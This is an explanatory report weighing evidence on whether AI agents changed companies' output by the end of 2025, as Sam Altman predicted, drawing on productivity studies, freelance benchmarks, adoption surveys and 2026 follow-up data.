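LeadDev describes an analysis by a University of Chicago researcher, which found that companies that used Cursor's agent by default merged 39% more pull requests than companies that didn't. They did not have to undo or fix their changes more often. This is probably the best evidence that agents raised output at companies other than their makers. But the main comparison was between 24 organisations and eight others, and companies that adopt an agent early may differ from the rest in many ways.

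*Productivity effects across generations of AI coding tools*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, concludes that large gains on individual tasks had turned only partly into software that companies shipped and people used. According to MIT Sloan, the researchers studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, through six stages from writing lines of code to releasing a finished product. Four major app marketplaces had moderately more new apps, but total usage did not rise.

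The paper attributes this to the human work that remains, such as review. It estimates the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort at 0.25, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. A standard production function with this elasticity is

Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3),

where Y is finished software, A is what the AI contributes and H is human effort. The equal weights are only for illustration. If A and H both start at 1 and the AI's contribution doubles, Y rises by 21%. Even if A becomes infinite, Y rises by only 26%, because people still have to do their part. A company could therefore have agents writing enormous amounts of code and see a fairly modest change in what it sells.

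Quality varied from one agent to another. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) examined 37,623 pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025. Developers later reversed 6.1% of those by Codex, 11.5% of those by people and 14.5% of those by Devin. People may have given Codex easier tasks, so its lower rate doesn't show that it wrote better code than people did.

The comparison between agents is also unreliable, because different projects use different agents. In *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026), 285 of 392 repositories had received pull requests from only one agent, which makes it hard to separate the agent's quality from the project's standards. The same study found that projects merged 9.6% of agents' pull requests within two minutes and without any recorded review or comment, compared with 2.9% of people's. Some of the extra merged code may have had less scrutiny.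 OpenAI's 70% and Cursor's 39% are both based on counts of merges, but *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites research on 1,210 merged bug fixes which found that a merge is weak evidence of the code's quality afterwards.

### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published in October 2025, tested agents on a much wider range of work. It consists of 240 paid freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video, game development and data analysis. The average project had taken a freelancer nearly 29 hours. Each agent received the client's brief and files, and human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

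Manus did best, with 2.5%, or six projects out of 240. ChatGPT agent scored 1.3%. These scores are strong evidence against the idea that agents could take a project from a manager as an employee would. They are weaker evidence against Altman's wording, because an agent that did four-fifths of a project well would score nothing, even though it might save a freelancer days of work. Many projects also needed specialist design or video software that the agents could barely operate.

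### What followed in 2026

Coding agents improved sharply just before Altman's deadline. Fowler (2026), in *November Inflection*, dates the turning point to November 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, and quotes Willison's view that many harder coding problems suddenly became solvable. Companies then had about five weeks left in 2025 to change their output.

Most of Codex's user growth came after 2025. *Codex Subagents & Claude 1M Context Fix Agent Workflows*, a summary posted online around March 2026, put Codex at more than two million weekly users, four times as many as in January. If that is right, Codex had only about half a million at the turn of the year, which is not obviously more than ChatGPT agent had kept after most of its users left. Codex therefore stood out in 2025 for the work people did with it rather than for its number of users.

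Codex passed five million weekly users at the end of May and six million on 12 July, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates* (2026). By 21 July OpenAI reported ten million, but that figure also includes users of the new ChatGPT Work. It is the company's own estimate and counts anyone active in a given week, paying or not. Altman had also repeatedly reset usage limits to encourage people to use the agents more. ChatGPT agent's user numbers had peaked around its launch, so a count from ChatGPT Work's second week can't show whether people kept using it.

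By then, more than a million people were using Codex for work other than software development, and companies' finance teams were using OpenAI's agents for month-end reports. This spread into other office work had not happened in 2025.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimated how often agents complete the company's researchers' tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%, as The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reported. The rate varied widely by kind of work. It was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). OpenAI cautioned that researchers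 may have changed which tasks they delegated, so better models may not explain all of the improvement.

The researchers valued the agents. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the best agents for three months. Some still complained of "AI slop" and poor research judgment.

The earliest figures in these trends are more relevant to Altman's forecast than the latest ones. In March 2026, three months after his deadline, agents at OpenAI still failed to finish more than three-quarters of the two-to-four-hour tasks on their own. Anthropic estimated that Claude led less than 1% of the company's research and development work in February and 26% in August, The Rundown AI reported. "Led" meant that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. So even at the company that made Claude Code,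 agents led almost none of this work when 2025 ended.

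## How many companies used agents, and whether their output changed

The middle and strong readings of Altman's prediction depend on what happened at companies that don't make AI or sell software, which are most companies. Surveys from 2025 put the share of companies using AI between a tenth and almost nine-tenths. Most of these surveys counted any use of AI, including drafting emails with a chatbot, so they can't show how many companies used agents.

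### Use of any AI

The US government surveys employers about every two weeks in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey. For most of 2025, it asked whether a business had used AI in the previous two weeks "in producing goods or services". The share answering yes rose from 3.7% in autumn 2023 to 9.7% in early August 2025, according to Anthropic's September 2025 Economic Index report. One in four businesses in the information sector said yes, roughly ten times the rate in hotels and restaurants.

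In November the question changed to cover AI use "in any business function", according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). A shop that used a chatbot for its advertising or accounts could now answer yes. EIG, an American think tank, puts the rate at 10% in September under the old question and 17.3% in November under the new one. Most of this jump came from the new wording. The old rate had risen by 5.4 percentage points in about 20 months, so two more months at that pace would have added about half a point.

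Between November 2025 and January 2026, 18% of American firms used AI in some business function, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper. The figure is 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees, because large firms use AI more. Any company that uses agents also uses AI, so the share of American firms using agents when Altman's deadline passed was probably no more than about 18%. It could have been higher, because the person answering the survey may not know about every AI tool the firm uses.

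### Why the published rates differ so much

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports that 78% of American firms were using AI in November 2025, 60 percentage points above the Census figure for about the same time.

Company size can explain only part of the gap. Among firms with at least 250 employees, 37% told the Census Bureau in the first half of 2026 that they used AI. Even if every executive in the other survey worked for a firm that large, a 41-point gap would remain.

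Differences in the questions probably explain much of the rest. Yotzov and colleagues gave executives a list of technologies, including text generation, visual content creation, robotics and autonomous vehicles, and asked which ones their firm was currently using. A list reminds people of uses they might otherwise forget, and a firm counted as a user if its executive ticked just one item. The Census form had a yes-or-no question about the previous two weeks. In the four countries Yotzov and colleagues surveyed, 69% of firms used something on the list, but only 41% used language models to generate text. Agents run on language models, so 41% is the more relevant figure, though it still includes firms that only use a chatbot.

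The respondents differ too. The executives belong to unpaid panels run mostly by central banks, and may know more about their firms' technology, or be more interested in it, than the people who fill out a government form.

### Pilots and scaled use of agents

The consulting firm McKinsey asked about agents separately in its survey for *The state of AI in 2025* (Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues, 2025), which covered 1,993 people at all levels of their organisations between 25 June and 29 July. It defined agents as AI systems "capable of autonomously planning and executing multiple steps in a workflow" and asked how far each organisation had got with them in 11 business functions, such as IT, marketing and human resources.

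While 88% of respondents said their organisation regularly used some kind of AI, 39% said their organisation was experimenting with agents and another 23% said it was scaling them. No more than 10% said their organisation was scaling agents in any one function. Agents were most common in IT, where they handled service-desk requests, and in knowledge management, where they did research.

McKinsey also counts a company as "scaling" agents when it is expanding their use in at least one function, which could be true before most people in that department have the tool. Whether 23% is a "sizeable" share of companies is debatable, but most of those companies were scaling agents in only one or two functions. The middle reading requires changes in several kinds of office work, so these figures are fairly strong evidence against it.

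McKinsey's survey figures are also early. OpenAI released ChatGPT agent 12 days before the survey closed, and Codex grew fastest in the autumn, after the survey was over. McKinsey repeated the survey in 2026, and the results give some idea of what happened in between.

### How much the agents did alone

Anthropic classified a sample of transcripts from its programming interface (API), which companies use to build Claude into their own software. It found that 77% showed automation, mostly complete delegation of a task, while 12% showed augmentation, in which a person refines the work with Claude or learns from it. The split was nearly even on Anthropic's chatbot. About 44% of the API transcripts involved computing and mathematical tasks, and roughly 10% involved office and administrative work.

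Companies were delegating work to AI, but much of it may not have involved agents. A company whose program sends Claude a job application and gets back a score has delegated a task, even if Claude answers in one step and uses no tools. The percentages are also shares of transcripts, so one customer with heavy use can affect them more than a thousand customers with light use.

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence on agents. Its survey ran from late July to late October 2025 and covered 306 people who build agents. The paper analysed the 86 systems that were in production or in a pilot. Of the 60 respondents who answered a question about how many steps the agent takes before a person intervenes, 68% said ten at most and 47% said fewer than five.

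The researchers also interviewed 20 teams, and in 16 cases people had laid out the sequence of tasks in advance. One system helps clinicians get approval from insurers. It always looks up the patient's coverage first, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, and then identifies risks. Anthropic's guide would probably call this a workflow and not an agent. It does work that someone would otherwise have to do, but it doesn't take on whole projects as an employee would.

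These systems covered 26 fields, and 44% of those classified were used in finance and banking. But Pan and colleagues found their respondents through professional networks and events for people who build agents, so their results can't be used to estimate how common such systems were. They write that "successful agent deployments with real-world users are scarce". Only 39% of the teams had compared their agent with ordinary software or with people doing the same job. For the rest, it would be hard to say whether the agent had changed output.

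### Whether output changed

The broadest evidence on output comes from Yotzov and colleagues. They surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026, around Altman's deadline, and asked how AI had affected each firm over the previous three years. More than 90% of executives reported no effect on employment, and 89% reported none on productivity, defined as sales per employee.

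The researchers calculated an average by counting a large change (more than 5%) as 7.5%, a small one as 2.5% and no change as zero. This gave a productivity gain of 0.29% over three years. The average would be about the same if 11% of firms had a small gain and the rest had none (0.11 × 2.5% ≈ 0.28%). A company with $100 million in annual sales and a constant number of staff would gain an extra $290,000. British firms in information and communications reported a larger gain, 0.8%, which fits the evidence that software came first.

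These figures cover every kind of AI, so agents can't have added more than the total unless other AI tools lowered productivity. That makes the figures strong evidence against the strong reading, but they are compatible with the weak one, because 11% of this sample is several hundred firms, and most of those that noticed an effect said it was positive.

The survey could have missed some effects. An executive whose firm gained half a percent might well have answered "no impact", and better work raises sales per employee only if customers buy more or pay more. Executives also had to guess what would have happened without AI, and the developers in METR's trial misjudged AI's effect even on their own work.

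On average, the executives predicted that AI would raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, nearly five times the gain they had seen so far. They also expected it to raise output by 0.8% and cut employment by 0.7%. American executives expected a productivity gain of about 2.3%.

McKinsey's respondents reported effects more often. In the 2025 survey, 39% attributed at least some of their organisation's operating profit to AI, though most of these put the share below 5%. A third said AI had improved revenue growth. Singla and colleagues surveyed people at all levels and did not ask about agents separately in these questions, so the difference may be due more to who answered than to any difference in their companies' output.

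### The "95%" figure

Sceptics often cite *The GenAI Divide*, a July 2025 report from MIT's Project NANDA, in which Challapally, Pease and colleagues wrote that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI.

The figure matches their finding about custom-built and specialised AI tools, which 60% of organisations had evaluated, 20% had piloted and 5% had put into production. On this count, the 95% includes organisations that never ran a pilot. A quarter of those that ran one put a tool into production (5 ÷ 20), which is not obviously bad for a new technology. More organisations, nearly 40%, reported deploying general chatbots.

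The sample was also small. The researchers interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at conferences, and reviewed about 300 publicly announced projects. Five percent of the survey group would be about eight people. Conference audiences don't represent companies in general, and the data can't cover the second half of 2025. The report suggests that many companies struggled to get past the pilot stage, as McKinsey also found, but it can't show that 95% of AI projects failed or that agents left output unchanged.

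### What national statistics can show

Official productivity statistics divide the economy's output by the hours people worked. They don't record which companies used agents, so they can't show whether agents caused a rise or fall. If agents had raised output by 10% at companies that produce 2% of national output, national output would have risen by only 0.2%. Productivity growth often varies by more than this from year to year for unrelated reasons.

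Strong productivity figures for 2025 would therefore not confirm Altman's forecast, and they could reflect job cuts instead of higher output. Weak figures would refute the forecast only if it is read as predicting a very large effect.

Economists disagree about how much AI will raise productivity. Yotzov and colleagues cite Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will increase the output America gets from the same labour and capital by at most 0.66% in total over ten years. They also cite Briggs and Kodnani's estimate that generative AI could add 1.5 percentage points to annual labour productivity growth for a decade. An effect of the size Acemoglu predicts would be too small to detect in a single year's statistics. The effect Briggs and Kodnani predict should become visible within a few years, though economists would still have to show that AI had caused it.

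### Altman's explanation

In August 2026, Altman told the podcaster David Senra that he had been wrong about the speed of change because "the economy just has so much inertia". People keep buying from the same companies and using their tools in the same way, he said, and "we've all been too ambitious on timelines", as TechSpot's *We've all been too ambitious* (2026) reported. The longer quotation in Windows Central's *OpenAI's Sam Altman just admitted he was "wrong" about AI* shows that he was describing his expectations after GPT-4 came out in 2023, when he thought the software business would be "up for grabs right away", and was not retracting his January 2025 prediction.

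In May, Altman told a conference in Sydney that OpenAI's leaders had been "roughly right" about the technology but "pretty wrong" about its social and economic effects, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI’s Altman Says AI Unlikely to Lead to ‘Jobs Apocalypse’* (2026). He had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level office jobs by then.

People who built agents reported problems with the technology itself, so inertia doesn't fully explain why companies were slow to use agents in 2025. When Pan and colleagues asked builders about their priorities, 38% put reliability and related technical problems first, compared with 17% for compliance and 3% for governance. Interviewed teams often gave agents read-only access, or had a person approve each important step, because they did not trust agents to work unsupervised. This fits with the experience of people who gave up on ChatGPT agent.

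Limited access to information may also have held companies back. Anthropic found that companies tend to give Claude much longer inputs for complex tasks, and that inputs twice as long go with outputs only about 30% longer (2^0.38 ≈ 1.3). A coding agent can read the whole repository, but an agent writing a sales strategy may need information that account managers have never written down. Companies can fix some of this by organising their records, which takes time and money. Anthropic inferred the problem from the length of transcripts and did not ask companies what had limited their use of agents.

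Altman's explanation best fits the evidence on reorganising work. Among the 6% of McKinsey's respondents who reported the largest benefits from AI, 55% said their organisation had fundamentally redesigned how it worked, compared with 20% of the others. Redesigning work may make AI more useful, or companies may redesign their work only once AI has proved useful.

In early 2025, American firms adopted AI about as fast as they had planned. Around 9% expected at the start of the year to be using it within six months, and the actual rate at the end of June was in line with that, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). Around the turn of 2026, about 22% expected to be using AI within six months, but adoption fell a little short, staying between 17% and 20% through May.

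In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that most people had expected too little. This seems to contradict Altman's conclusion. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and the general public were furthest off. AI experts did better but were still too cautious, as was Todd. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that what they predicted within six months would usually take six to 18.

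The two views are compatible, because Todd was mainly scoring progress in AI and Altman was talking about the economy. AI can improve faster than most people expect while companies take longer than Altman expected to use it. Todd's rule comes from forecasts of AI progress, and there is little reason to think it also applies to companies' output. If it did, Altman's one-year forecast would come true between the end of 2025 and the end of 2027.

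### Wrong or early?

McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people between 4 May and 8 June 2026. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that large organisations had moved ahead with agents but that the effect on profits had not grown.

| Share of McKinsey's respondents | June–July 2025 | May–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling agents, organisations with over $1 billion in revenue | 27% | 40% |
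| Scaling agents, smaller organisations | About 22% | 22% |
| Scaling agents in the most common single function | 10% | 12% |
| Attribute any operating profit to AI | 39% | 37% |
| Attribute at least 5% of operating profit to AI and call its value significant | 6% | 6% |

If use at large organisations grew steadily between the two surveys, about 34% of them were scaling agents at the end of 2025. The true figure may be lower, because coding agents didn't improve sharply until that November.

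The growth at large organisations suggests that better agents led to more use, as one would expect if unreliability had been holding companies back. Smaller organisations had access to the same models, but their use barely grew. Inertia, or a shortage of people who could set the agents up, seems a more likely reason for this than unreliability. By then, about one in five respondents also said that operating costs had limited their organisation's use of AI.

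Altman therefore seems to have predicted adoption by large companies too early. The 2026 survey shows little sign that output had changed as he predicted, even by then. Eighty percent of respondents said AI had made them personally more productive, but people judge their own productivity poorly, and the share reporting any effect on profits was flat. Employment also changed less than companies expected. In 2025, 32% predicted that AI would shrink their workforce within a year, but in 2026 only 14% said it had.

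Software is again the clearest exception. Nearly a third of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because it could build its own with coding agents. That is a change in what these companies produce, although much of this software is presumably for their own use. Tinkoff and colleagues don't say how many of these decisions date from 2025.
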